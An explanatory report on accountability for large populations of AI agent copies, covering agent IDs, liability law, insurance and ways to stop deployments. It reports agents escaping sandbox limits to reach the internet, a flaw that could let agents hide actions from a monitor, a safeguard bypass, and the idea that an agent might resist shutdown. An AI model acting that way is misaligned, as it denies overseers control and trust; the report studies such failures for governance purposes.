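An ID that anyone can forge may be worse than none. An attacker could send spam under another user's ID, and the innocent user might be unable to prove that the system was at fault. Chan and colleagues describe three attacks and a defence against each:

1. Someone alters the ID on its way to the recipient. The encryption that protects ordinary web traffic prevents this.
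2. Someone invents an ID and claims that a well-known deployer issued it. To prevent this, the deployer signs each ID with a secret key, and recipients check the signature with a matching public key.
3. Someone copies a genuine ID and attaches it to a different agent. The signature on the ID is still valid, so the deployer has to bind the ID to each output, for example by signing the two together.

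A valid signature on an ID does not guarantee that the ID's contents are true. Chan and colleagues note that by April 2024 OpenAI had released several new versions of GPT-4 without updating the system card, which describes the model's tests and risks. A correctly signed ID could have linked to that outdated card.

Another limit is that a key proves only that the sender has it. *Binding Agent ID* (2025) argues that a key does not show who the operator is or whether the agent is still running its original program. The paper proposes combining a biometric check of the operator, a public record on a blockchain and a cryptographic proof that a particular program ran, and it reports a working prototype. But the bookkeeping company's eleven agents may all run the same program, so identifying the program would not be enough to tell them apart.

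Withdrawing an ID works only if other parties learn that it has been withdrawn. A service can cancel an agent's access token, but the agent can still use its tokens at other services. If several services see the same ID, they can all report the agent to its deployer, who can then investigate and shut it down. Chan and colleagues say that everyone who can see an ID should ideally learn when it has been compromised, but they don't set out a procedure for this.

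Website certificates offer two methods for invalidating an agent's ID. The issuer can publish a list of withdrawn IDs, which works if recipients check it, or give every ID a short life. If an ID expires after an hour, a thief can use it for an hour at most, even at a service that never checks the list. Sub-agents complicate both methods. If a bookkeeping agent has ten sub-agents, withdrawing its ID leaves theirs valid unless the deployer withdraws those too, and even that stops the sub-agents only from doing things that require an ID.

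### Standards and disclosure in 2026

The industry has mostly adapted existing tools. According to *AI Identity*, the main approach treats an agent as a workload (a program running in a data centre) instead of as a user. A standard called SPIFFE gives each workload a certificate with a name that looks like a web address. The first part of the name identifies the organisation and the rest identifies the program. If the company uses one name for its whole bookkeeping service, all 50 copies share it. The standard therefore helps trace an act to a copy only if the company adds a part to the name for each copy.

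Another scheme, AIMS, issues credentials that name both the agent and its human or organisational owner. Agents can use the A2A protocol to communicate with other agents, and MCP to use tools. MCP works with OAuth 2.1, which lets a user give software limited access to an account without handing over the password. An OAuth token can show that the user granted access, but it doesn't necessarily show which of the user's agents used it.

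In February 2026 the cybersecurity centre of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a non-binding concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and Artificial Intelligence Agent Identity and Authorization*. The paper proposed a demonstration project using standards such as OAuth and SPIFFE, and it asked companies how they identify agents, limit their access and record their actions. *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (2024) had urged governments to go further and actively support standards under which agents show which developer is accountable.

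Current products often don't disclose even that an agent is involved. The 2025 AI Agent Index, which academic researchers published in February 2026, covers 30 widely used agents. For 21 of them, it found no documented practice of telling users or outsiders by default that they were dealing with an AI system. A website that one of these agents visits may have no reason to ask for an identifier.

### Privacy, cost and evasion

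A long-lived ID can expose an agent's user even if it doesn't contain a name. If several websites record the same ID and share that data, they can follow the agent across the internet, much as advertisers follow people with cookies. A personal assistant's history of purchases and searches would reveal a lot about its owner. Chan and colleagues also worry that companies could rank users by their agents' records and unfairly deny service to some, and that governments could force deployers to reveal who is behind an agent.

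Chan and colleagues' main reply to concerns about tracking is selective disclosure. The deployer keeps the table that connects IDs with users, a website sees only what it needs, and an authority gets the name only if the law allows. This reduces everyday tracking, but the table remains a target for thieves and for an overreaching government. Issuing a new ID for every task would make tracking harder, but investigators would have to rely on the same table. Chan and colleagues therefore suggest limited trials where agents can do the most damage, such as in large payments or contact with strangers, rather than IDs everywhere.

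Storing the records is cheap. An agent that writes 45 tokens a second without a break produces about 16 megabytes of text a day. A million such agents would produce about 1,400 terabytes in 90 days, which would cost $28,000 a month to store at $20 per terabyte. The files and web pages that the agents read would add to this, though a deployer can store repeated text just once. Reading the records costs far more, as the investigators of the Hugging Face attack found. Labels would reduce that work, because investigators could go straight to the copies involved.

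Evasion is a harder problem, because a criminal can download open weights, run the agents privately and attach no IDs. Chan and colleagues reply that services can demand IDs. A bank could refuse large transfers by agents without one, and a website could limit how many requests an unidentified visitor may send. So that honest people who run their own models don't lose access, they suggest an automatic service for issuing IDs, modelled on Let's Encrypt, which gives websites free certificates. But Let's Encrypt checks only that the applicant controls the website, so an equivalent for agents might not reveal who the applicant is.

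The attack on Perplexity shows the weakness of limits on unidentified visitors. Its busiest burst had about 48,000 requests in 13 minutes. Spread evenly over 290 addresses, that is about 13 requests a minute from each, which a website could easily mistake for a person clicking quickly. A service could require an ID from every visitor that can't prove it is human, but that would also burden its human users. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* acknowledges that services that also deal with people may find it harder to demand IDs.

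IDs could still help with accidents, which account for many of the known incidents. OpenAI, AISI and Trajectory Labs were running tests and had not set out to harm the outsiders their agents reached. Organisations like these could attach IDs without giving up any of their aims. But their agents also found routes the testers had not planned for, such as web-reading services and other people's accounts. If the deployer's software attaches the ID to requests on the approved route, a request that leaves by another route may carry none.

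## Who answers for what many copies do

Even a complete trace of a harmful act only lists the people who contributed to it. Someone still has to decide which of them must explain the act and which must pay for the damage.

### The problem of many hands

The political theorist Dennis Thompson named this difficulty the problem of many hands in a 1980 article on the moral responsibility of public officials. Many officials shape a government policy, and if it injures people, each can say that their part was small or that someone else made the decision. In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to computing. One of her cases was the Therac-25, a radiation machine that gave several patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, partly because of faulty software. She also warned that people can use the computer as a scapegoat.

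In *Governing AI Agents*, Noam Kolt, a law professor at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, finds the same problem with AI agents. One company may design the model, another may offer agents that run on it, and a third may use them. Kolt cites research suggesting that companies may divide the work this way partly to blur who is responsible.

Adding copies of an AI system doesn't add people who can be held responsible for what the copies do. If 200 clerks send false invoices, any of them might have questioned the instruction, and a court can later ask each of them why they didn't. If 200 copies do the work instead, none of those clerks is there to object or be questioned, and the few people still involved are connected to far more acts. Every copy reflects the developer's design decisions, while thousands of deployers and users who don't know one another control what the copies do.

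When many companies use copies of the same model, information about a fault is divided between them and the developer. Suppose a fault causes one false invoice at each of a thousand companies. Each company may think its own case is a fluke. Only the developer could see the pattern, if the companies report their cases, but the developer doesn't know what the invoices should have said.

### Two hundred false invoices

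Suppose a company that maintains rented housing runs 5,000 agents, one for each building, on a model it rents from the developer over the internet. One employee supervises all the agents. A regional manager instructs them to bill tenants for all outstanding repairs by Friday. Because of a fault, the model treats a repair as finished if the tenant cancelled it after the parts arrived. Two hundred of the buildings have one such repair each, so their agents each send a tenant a false invoice for €600, or €120,000 in total.

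| | What they probably knew | What they could have done |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | That the model sometimes misreads the status of an order, if its tests covered this | Corrected the model for every customer |
| Company | That tenants cancel repairs, and that invoices go out without approval | Tried the agents on past repairs, or required approval |
| Supervisor | Nothing about these invoices until a tenant complained | Checked a sample and warned tenants not to pay |
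| Regional manager | That tenants had cancelled some repairs | Given a clearer instruction |

The company could have found the fault with little testing. It affects 4 per cent of the buildings, so trial runs for 74 buildings chosen at random would have had a 95 per cent chance of revealing it (1 − 0.96⁷⁴). The supervisor had under six seconds per agent in an eight-hour day, so she couldn't have read every invoice. Comparing 50 random invoices with the repair records would have given her an 87 per cent chance of finding a false one, though only after the agents had sent them.

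Each of the four can still blame another. The developer can say the company should have tested the agents on its own records, and the company can reply that it paid for a model that was supposed to handle office work. The supervisor can say nobody could watch 5,000 agents, and the manager can say any clerk would have known not to bill for a cancelled repair.

Kolt suggests allocating liability according to who could have prevented the harm and who has the resources to remedy it. Relevant factors include who has access to safety tests and who can change how an agent works. By this standard, the developer and the company would share most of the liability, and the two employees would bear little. The standard doesn't settle how the developer and the company should divide the cost. The developer could have protected all its customers with one correction, but only the company could decide to send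 invoices without approval. If courts gave too much weight to resources, wealthy developers would pay for harm caused by careless deployers, who would then have less reason to take care.

### Agency law

In common-law countries such as the United States and Britain, agency law covers people who act on behalf of someone else, called the principal. The Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of American law, makes a principal liable for an agent's wrongful act if the act was within the agent's authority or the principal later approved it. A rule like this works well for large numbers of agents. The company gave all 5,000 agents the same authority, so a court could decide once whether that authority covered the false invoices and apply the answer to all 200.

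However, an AI agent isn't an agent in the legal sense, because the Restatement requires an agent to be a person or an organisation with legal capacity. Kolt therefore draws ideas from agency law rather than applying it directly. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) similarly treats the law as a specification of harms to avoid and goals to meet. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026), a review of such proposals, notes that they rely heavily on common law and leave out civil-law systems, which include those of most European countries.

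Courts and tribunals have already held companies responsible for what their software did. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) cites *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), in which an airline's chatbot gave a customer false information. The airline argued that the chatbot was effectively a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, but the Canadian tribunal called this argument "remarkable" and rejected it. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), a Singapore court held a cryptocurrency exchange to trades that software had made, although no human had authorised or foreseen those particular trades.

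A victim may also be able to sue the supplier. In *Mobley v Workday* (2024), a US court let a claim proceed that a company selling AI software for screening job applicants had acted as the employer's agent. If claims like this succeed, applicants rejected by many different employers because of the same fault could all sue the one supplier.

Under agency law, a principal's liability for an agent's wrongs depends partly on how much control the principal has over the agent. Kolt quotes the philosopher Matthew Oliver's warning that operators of AI programs could then avoid liability by failing to control them, if courts applied this principle to AI. Running more agents per supervisor would also weaken control and so reduce liability. A company with one supervisor for 5,000 agents controls each agent less than a company with one for every 50, so it could owe less for the same false invoice.

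Accountability is also harder when an AI agent starts sub-agents. Under the Restatement, an agent normally needs the principal's consent to appoint a sub-agent, and then answers to the principal for what the sub-agent does. But an AI agent that starts a hundred sub-agents can't compensate anyone for their mistakes, so the deployer can't recover its losses from that agent. Blycha and colleagues think the reason for requiring consent may apply even more strongly to AI, because an agent can create sub-agents faster than any principal could review them. A deployer can give or refuse consent in advance by limiting how many sub-agents an agent may start.

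### Negligence

A person is negligent if they fail to take reasonable care and someone suffers foreseeable harm as a result. Under the Restatement, a principal is liable for negligence in selecting, training, supervising or otherwise controlling an agent. Kolt proposes a comparable rule for those who design, deploy and supervise AI agents. The maintenance company chose the model, wrote its instructions and gave one employee 5,000 agents to supervise, and each decision could be challenged as negligent.

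Courts weigh the cost of a precaution against the likelihood and seriousness of the harm, so running more copies can increase the care the law requires. Suppose the 74 trial runs cost €2,000. For a single agent, the expected loss without them is €24 (4 per cent of €600), so skipping them is reasonable. For 5,000 agents, the expected loss is €120,000, but the trials still cost €2,000 because the results apply to every copy, so the company has little excuse for skipping them.

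The supervisor is a less plausible defendant, because no reasonable employee could have read every invoice. The failure was probably the company's decision to rely on her. Kolt also cites the legal scholars Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, who argue that people shouldn't owe a lower duty of care because they use an AI agent instead of a human one.

Lawyers disagree about whether such harm is foreseeable. Kolt doubts that foreseeability is a suitable requirement for AI agents, because their behaviour is hard to predict. Blycha and colleagues reply that only the kind of harm has to be foreseeable, not the exact way it happens. Agents have exceeded their instructions in many published incidents, so a deployer should expect such failures even if it can't predict which invoice will be wrong. By this reasoning, a company can't defend itself by arguing that its agents are unpredictable.

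Many copies can also do harm before a company has time to learn of a problem. When clerks make mistakes over several weeks, the first complaint puts the company on notice, and a court can easily find it negligent if it carries on unchanged. But 200 agents can send 200 false invoices in a minute, before anyone has opened the first, so any negligence must lie in how the company prepared.

The law holds professionals with special skills to a higher standard, so a court might also hold an accounting agent to a higher standard than a general-purpose one. Kolt worries that this could discourage well-resourced developers from building specialised agents, leaving the work to smaller companies whose agents may be less safe.

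### Product liability

Product law has long dealt with cases where one defect leads to many claims. If a carmaker sells 5,000 cars with the same faulty brake design and the brakes fail in 200 of them, those 200 owners can all use the same engineering evidence, and the carmaker can recall the other 4,800 before they fail. A fault in a model's weights is similar. It may be easier to repair, since the developer can correct a model it hosts without waiting for users to do anything.

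The cause is harder to establish, though, because an agent's behaviour depends on its instructions as well as its weights. The developer could blame the maintenance company's system prompt for the false invoices. The tenants would have a strong reply if other companies' agents had made the same mistake under different prompts. But to show this, they would need records from companies that have no connection with them.

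The European Union has revised its Product Liability Directive, and member states must apply the new version from 9 December 2026. It covers products that reach the market after that date. Several of its rules matter for copies of an AI model:

- Software counts as a product, including AI systems that customers use over the internet.
- A manufacturer is liable for a defective product even if it took every reasonable care.
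- In judging whether a product is defective, courts must consider its ability to keep learning or acquire new features after its release.
- Courts can order a manufacturer to disclose evidence. They can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely.

The original 1985 directive let member states cap a producer's total liability for deaths and injuries from "identical items with the same defect", as long as the cap was at least 70 million ecus (the euro's predecessor). The revised directive has no such option, so a developer whose model injures people in many places can't rely on a national cap.

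Even so, the directive wouldn't help the 200 tenants. It covers death, injury, damage to property and loss of data, except property and data used for work, and only individuals can claim. A false invoice causes a purely financial loss, so the tenants would have to rely on national law, which would normally entitle anyone who paid by mistake to a refund. If the same fault had made the agents switch off the heating, and frozen pipes had burst and ruined tenants' furniture, the directive could apply. Many of the mistakes office agents make will probably fall outside it, because agents that handle documents and payments mostly cause financial losses.

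American law is less settled. Blycha and colleagues quote Anthropic's warning to investors, in the registration statement for its planned share offering, that it may face claims over its agents' actions "even where the customer configured, deployed, or supervised the agent". A developer's contract can require customers to reimburse it for such claims, but a tenant who never signed that contract can normally still sue the developer.

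Many of the tenants may never sue, because a dispute over €600 is hardly worth a lawyer's fee. A public authority can instead sue over the whole practice. On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over several alleged cyberattacks involving its agents, including the one on Hugging Face. The state alleges that OpenAI endangered the public by developing and testing highly capable models without adequate safeguards, and that it made misleading statements about safety. The case concerns how the company ran its agents in general, so the state doesn't need a separate claim for each agent. The court has not yet ruled on the allegations.

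### Can one person answer for thousands of agents?

Blycha and colleagues argue that a person legally responsible for many agents can't keep up with what they do. If the maintenance company names its supervisor as the person responsible for all 5,000, the tenants have someone to complain to, but she couldn't have stopped the invoices.

One reply is that organisations already answer for acts that no manager saw. An employer is normally liable for wrongs its staff commit in the course of their work, even if it supervised them carefully. Directors don't approve each transaction, but the law expects them to maintain systems that report serious risks to them. According to Blycha and colleagues, this duty can make directors responsible even for agents that staff use without permission, because directors ought to know that staff do this.

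Blycha and colleagues largely accept this reply. They point out that the law has long let people control large workforces by delegating limited authority. They compare a person responsible for agents to an investor who sets the prices at which a computer may buy and sell shares. Each trade can fairly be attributed to the investor, who made the decision in advance. They propose a system in which the responsible person writes limits in advance and software checks every act against them. They are testing this system in simulations but have not yet published results. They concede that written limits can leave out something important. For example, a rule that agents may bill only existing tenants, and for no more than €1,000, would have allowed all 200 false invoices.

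Organisations don't always have to stand by acts that nobody decided on. In the 2018 Australian case *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation*, a court held that a computer-generated letter from the tax office did not record a decision, because no authorised officer had gone through the mental process of reaching one. The taxpayer therefore couldn't rely on the letter, whereas the airline had to answer for what its chatbot said.

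Compensating people for harm doesn't establish who inside an organisation was responsible for it. Under Australia's Robodebt scheme, which used a simple automated calculation and no AI agents, the government wrongly claimed debts from hundreds of thousands of people. It later refunded the money and paid compensation, but the country still needed a royal commission to establish what ministers and officials had known.

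In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) argue that a person can be morally responsible for what an agent does without watching each act. In their account, the person for whom the agent acts sets out in advance its purposes, the limits of its authority, the considerations it must weigh and when it must ask, then later inspects what it did and revises these terms. If the agent causes harm, that person must answer for it whether or not they were at fault, because they had the chance to take precautions.

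Having to answer is different from deserving blame. A person may be able to justify what the agent did, or may admit that it was wrong but show that they couldn't reasonably have known better. They are open to blame only if they can do neither. The regional manager could say that the company had told her the agents recognised cancelled repairs. If that was true, she would have an excuse, and the tenants would next question whoever had told her.

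Baum and colleagues argue that AI agents do not leave a gap in responsibility. The company that provides a system still has a duty to make it possible to oversee, and the deployer still has a duty to assign a competent overseer. Neither duty cancels the other, which weakens the excuse that too many parties were involved for any one of them to be responsible. The provider and deployer can still dispute how much compensation each owes.

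Baum and colleagues build their account around a research leader with one agent that handles her correspondence. With many agents, the account works better for setting the terms than for inspecting the results. The maintenance company could write one set of terms for 5,000 agents almost as easily as for one, but inspecting their work takes far more effort. Baum and colleagues say that a system fails their standard if it produces "a million machine-readable justifications no human can read", and that deployment should then be postponed. By that standard, one person can answer for 5,000 agents only if the company can summarise their work in a way that still reveals the false invoices.

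### Can a copy answer for itself?

If no human seems clearly responsible, one might try to hold the copy that sent the invoice responsible, but the law would first have to decide what counts as one agent. Arbel and colleagues consider counting each coherent bundle of beliefs and desires as one agent. The 5,000 billing agents have the same weights and therefore the same dispositions, so they might count as a single agent that made 200 mistakes. But nobody can yet read beliefs and desires from the weights, so a court would have to infer them from behaviour.

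Punishing a single copy would achieve very little. Suppose the company deletes one of the 200 agents. It loses that agent's context, but within seconds it can start a replacement with the same weights and the same fault. The other 4,999 agents learn nothing from the deletion unless somebody tells them. An instruction in their system prompt not to bill for cancelled repairs would work just as well without the deletion.

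Retraining the model would affect every copy, including those at other companies and the 4,800 agents that sent no false invoices. Those 4,800 had the same fault but had no cancelled repair to bill for. Retraining makes sense as a way to fix the fault, but as a punishment it would fall mostly on copies that had done nothing wrong.

Corporations have no bodies either, but Blycha and colleagues explain that legal punishment works on them because they act through people. A fine costs the owners money, and the directors may lose their positions or face personal penalties. A copy has no owners or directors inside it to feel the loss. Kolt quotes the legal scholars Mark Lemley and Bryan Casey: "robots don't necessarily care about money". Developers might train agents to care about it, but Oliver points out that an agent with its own financial interests would have a reason to put them before its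 user's. An agent that valued its own freedom might resist being shut down.

Kolt also objects that punishment often addresses the wrong problem. People who act for others tend to cause harm because their interests differ from those of the people they represent, whereas AI agents often cause harm because they can't do the task. The billing agents gained nothing from the false invoices. Blycha and colleagues consider it an open question whether sanctions would change agents' later conduct.

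Another possibility is to make an AI system a legal person with its own money, from which courts could compensate victims. The economists Gillian Hadfield and Andrew Koh describe this as one of two models of accountability. The other ties each agent to a legally responsible human. With copies, much would depend on how the law grouped them. If each of the 5,000 agents were a separate legal person, the company could give each one a few euros and let it go bankrupt when a claim arrived. If all 5,000 shared one fund of €120,000, the fund could cover this loss but might have nothing left for the next one. In either case, people would have to decide how much money to put in, and they could be held responsible for that decision.

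### Insurance

Insurance could compensate victims without waiting for a court to decide who was at fault. But copies of one model tend to fail together, so an insurer may not spread its risk much by covering more customers who use that model.

A policy must also specify whether 200 false invoices are one loss or 200. Suppose the maintenance company must reimburse the tenants and pays the first €1,000 of any loss itself. If each €600 invoice is a separate loss, the insurer pays nothing. If all 200 are one loss, the insurer pays €119,000. Product insurers often use batch clauses, which treat all claims from one defect as a single loss. If a popular model has a fault, the batch could include claims against thousands of companies with many different insurers, and each insurer would see only its own share.

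Blycha and colleagues warn that strict liability would expose deployers to a risk large enough to deter them from using agents, unless they had a practical way to manage or insure it. Insurers could make the risk more manageable by limiting how much cover they sell for any one model. Companies that wanted more cover would then have to divide their agents among several models, which would help only to the extent that those models fail at different times.

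## How a population of copies can be stopped, and which copies cannot

Who can stop the copies of a model depends mainly on who holds its weights. Stopping the copies is necessary to limit damage while it is still happening, since courts and insurers deal with damage already done.

### Who can stop which copies

| Where the copies run | Who can stop them | What a stop consists of | How long it takes | What may keep running |
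|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's own machines | The developer | Refusing requests and ending copies at the server | Seconds to hours | Sub-agents on other companies' models |
| A cloud partner's machines | The partner, usually with the developer | Withdrawing the model from the partner's service | Depends on their agreement | Copies at partners that haven't acted yet |
| A deployer's machines, under licence | The deployer | Unloading the weights after a notice | Until the deployer reads and obeys the notice | Any copies the deployer keeps |
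| Anyone's machines, from open weights | Each holder | A separate decision by each holder | No end date | Copies of every holder who carries on |
| A thief's machines | The thief, or police who find the machines | Seizing the machines and files | Unknown | Copies made from files the thief has passed on |

A developer can stop a million copies on its own machines almost as easily as one, because every request passes through its servers. The bookkeeping company can likewise stop its 50 running copies by shutting down its server. But if an agent was waiting overnight for a supplier's reply, its text is still on disk, and it may resume when the server restarts unless the company also cancels the task. Stopping an agent also doesn't undo its work. If it has deleted 40 wrong ledger entries and written only ten of the replacements, the ledger remains 30 entries short.

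Large developers also sell access through cloud companies that run the model in their own data centres, so stopping every copy requires those companies' cooperation. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), a framework for restricting AI models after release, advises developers to keep control of access and to take particular care where partners hold the weights. It also recommends warning customers in their contracts that the developer may restrict the model.

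If a deployer runs a licensed model on its own machines, the developer may be able to stop it only by writing to the deployer and relying on the contract. Even a willing recipient can be slow to see a message. Services Australia took about 35 hours to see OpenAI's email about the Medicare breach. A complete stop also becomes less likely as the number of licensees grows. If each has an independent 99 per cent chance of obeying a request to stop, the chance that all of them obey is 82 per cent with twenty licensees and almost zero with a thousand.

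### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. They share one underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners for defensive cybersecurity. At 5.21 pm Eastern time on 12 June, Anthropic received a US government order barring foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using either model, according to a company statement quoted by Willison (2026). Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order took effect immediately and that the company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time. It therefore suspended both models for everyone.

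The government lifted the controls on 30 June. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reported around midday on 1 July that Anthropic had restored global access to Fable 5, which puts the suspension at just under 19 days. Anthropic restored the model on its own platforms first and promised to restore it on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services as quickly as possible.

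The case shows that a developer can withdraw a model from all its customers at short notice, though Anthropic doesn't say when the last copy stopped or how long each cloud partner took. The withdrawal went further than the order required, because it also cut off every American user.

During the suspension, attackers may also have been able to get much of the capability that had worried the government from other models. Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic, which had an obvious interest in the result, says it tested less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, and found that they could identify the same vulnerabilities.

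### Measures short of a full stop

Anthropic had to choose a full shutdown because it couldn't apply a narrower restriction. O'Brien and colleagues list shutdown as one of five kinds of measure, along with restrictions on users, frequency of access, capabilities or features, and uses. They note that a developer can identify paying customers fairly easily, but not the people who use other companies' applications built on the model. Agent identifiers could help only if they were linked to the relevant attribute, which in June was nationality. Restricting access was easier for Mythos 5, which had a small group of selected partners. The government approved Mythos 5's return to a set of US organisations on 26 June, four days before lifting the controls.

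A rate limit reduces the number of tasks but not the chance that each one fails. At the one-in-a-million failure rate used earlier, a developer that cuts its volume from ten million tasks a day to one million can expect a tenth as many failures, but still has a 63 per cent chance of at least one each day. Rate limits therefore work better against harms that add up, such as spam, than against a single disaster.

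The limit also has to apply to all the copies together. If each bookkeeping agent may take ten actions an hour but can start any number of sub-agents, the limit does little to restrict the total. O'Brien and colleagues list caps on prompts, function calls, end users and applications, but not on how many copies one user may run at once. That cap seems an obvious addition now that agents start sub-agents.

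A model can remain largely useful after some of its tools are taken away. A bookkeeping agent that can no longer write to the ledger can still read invoices and suggest corrections. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI paused the use of its frontier models in research clusters for work that could run code or use tools to reach the internet. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI later restored code execution in a more restricted form.

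A developer can also go back to an earlier model. Anthropic does this for single requests: when a safety filter blocks a request to Fable 5, the older Opus 4.8 answers instead. Before the relaunch, Anthropic trained a new filter that it says blocks the technique in the Amazon report more than 99 per cent of the time, though the filter also blocks harmless coding requests more often. To switch a whole service back, a developer needs the old weights and enough chips to run them. The old model may have the same fault, so O'Brien and colleagues allow for withdrawing earlier versions too.

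They suggest that some measures should start automatically, especially when a failure develops quickly, while people decide the cases that need judgement. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) adds that such measures depend on continuous logging and monitoring, and on thresholds for when to use them. How much an automatic trigger should stop depends on how often it is wrong. If a monitor raises 10,000 false alarms a day, a deployer might let it suspend only the agent behind each alarm until someone has checked it, not the whole service.

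### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI expected a training run to stop automatically on 20 September 2026, but it kept running. An agent that was supposed to have no access to the live internet had questioned an outside chatbot. Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI* reports that monitoring detected this after about 15 minutes and that a person began reviewing it three minutes later. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), the failure of the automatic stop caused confusion about whether the run should have stopped. Staff ended the run manually about two and a half hours after the reviewer acknowledged the alert.

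Almost 90% of the delay therefore came after a person was already looking. A thousand agents each taking one action a minute would take 150,000 actions in those two and a half hours. Faster detection would have helped much less than a clear rule about who should stop the run and when.

OpenAI then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. Its safety case had assumed that the model couldn't reach the internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026) reports that OpenAI made the decision on Friday 25 September, five days after the incident.

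The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI as saying that it ended that pause on 1 October, when it resumed training and "internal inference". The 11 days seem to run from 20 September, when OpenAI stopped the first run, so the wider pause may have lasted only about six days. The phrase "internal inference" suggests that the pause applied to OpenAI's own use of the models and that customers kept their service.

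An earlier pause, after the attack on Hugging Face, was also partial. OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* also reports that its largest planned run remained on hold while smaller ones went ahead. Work on customer products continued, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

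Outsiders have had little chance to check whether OpenAI was ready to restart frontier AI training in October. The company had assigned teams of agents to break out of its restricted research environments, and the agents found previously unknown flaws that let them reach the internet. OpenAI says it fixed these flaws and barred internet access before resuming. The public learned of the restart on 23 October, three weeks after it happened, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

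A day earlier, METR and Redwood Research had published weaknesses they found in a separate pilot review, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitor. An unmonitored action can't set off an alarm, so a stop that depends on that alarm won't happen. OpenAI told the two groups it had patched the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

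OpenAI says it will slow or stop the development or deployment of any system it can't sufficiently safeguard, and that it expects to pause again. This leaves the company to judge when its own safeguards are sufficient.

### How dependence delays a stop

OpenAI's pauses mainly delayed its own research. Withdrawing a released model also interrupts customers' work, and O'Brien and colleagues expect companies to become more reluctant to withdraw a model as more people use it for more sensitive tasks. Customers may lose money or move to a competitor, and in some industries a sudden shutdown could cause deaths.

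Suppose the housing company with 5,000 billing agents suspects a serious fault that would cost €1 million a day. In the first week, its clerks can still take over, so a halt costs €10,000 a day. Stopping is worthwhile if the probability of the fault exceeds 1 per cent (10,000 ÷ 1,000,000). A year later, the clerks have left and a halt costs €200,000 a day, which raises the threshold to 20 per cent. If the company initially puts the probability at 0.6 per cent and each new incident doubles the odds, it would stop after the first incident in the first week, but only after the sixth a year later.

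This delay comes from losing the alternatives, not from growth alone. If the company ran ten times as many agents, and the harm and the losses from a halt both rose tenfold, the threshold would stay the same. The delay grows longer if the company bears the losses from a halt while tenants bear much of the harm, because the company then has less reason to count the harm in full.

The known withdrawals are weak evidence about this problem because they came so early. O'Brien and colleagues cite Microsoft's chatbot Tay, withdrawn after 16 hours for offensive output, and Meta's science model Galactica, withdrawn after three days for making things up. Fable 5 had also been available for only three days. Few customers can have reorganised their work around any of these systems. Nobody has yet tested a long suspension of a model that thousands of companies have used for a year.

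Service outages are the nearest substitute for evidence on how a deliberate halt would affect users. During a ChatGPT outage in June 2025, OpenAI recorded the first problems after 8.30 am Central European time and was still monitoring the recovery at 7.20 pm, according to Aktuálně.cz's *Jazykový model ChatGPT postihly výpadky, část potíží přetrvává*. Almost 1,500 people reported the outage on Downdetector, compared with 16,000 in an outage the previous November. These complaint counts don't show how much work stopped or what people used instead. Users also expect the service back soon after an outage and can postpone their work, so even a good record of lost hours would probably underestimate the disruption from a deliberate halt with no end date.

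Preparation can reduce the disruption caused by stopping a model. O'Brien and colleagues recommend that developers agree on fallbacks with their customers, such as a less capable system or human staff, and contact safety-critical users first. In one of their hypothetical cases, a developer limits prompts for everyone except approved customers such as emergency services. But a fallback needs spare capacity. If a popular model stopped, many customers would turn to its competitors on the same day, and the competitors might not be able to serve them all if chips were as scarce as they were in 2026.

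### Why nobody can recall open weights

The measures above work only while the developer controls access. O'Brien and colleagues exclude open models from their framework because such restrictions on them are "largely unenforceable". In July 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company was delaying its open model for further safety tests because weights can't be pulled back once they are out. On the same day, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K2, an open model with a trillion weights, so OpenAI's delay did not keep large open models off the market.

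A downloaded model can run without a connection to its developer. The developer may not know who has the file, and anyone who has it can make another perfect copy. If a thousand people have the file and 99 per cent delete it on request, ten people still have it, and any of them can publish it again.

Other companies can still reduce the number of copies. Websites that host the file can remove it, which makes new downloads harder. Services that run open models for customers can drop the model, ending every copy on their machines. Cloud companies can refuse to rent chips to someone who misuses the model, and O'Brien and colleagues discuss computing power as another point of control. None of these measures stops copies that people run on their own hardware. The eight-chip server described earlier can run about 150 copies of Llama 3 70B, so someone who owns one and loses access to rented chips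 might go from thousands of copies to about 150.

The developer also decides whether to publish the weights of its next model. Withholding them leaves the old copies running, but those copies fall further behind the best models. Defenders can use newer models to fix the weaknesses that the old one can exploit. This takes time, and it doesn't help much against harm the old model can already cause.

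### Stolen and self-replicating copies

If someone steals a closed model's weights, the developer can shut down all its own copies, but this does not stop the thief's. At first the thief may be the only other holder, so finding them quickly could still stop the stolen copies. But the thief has good reason to hide, and once the weights are public, the copies are as hard to stop as those of an open-wethe model.

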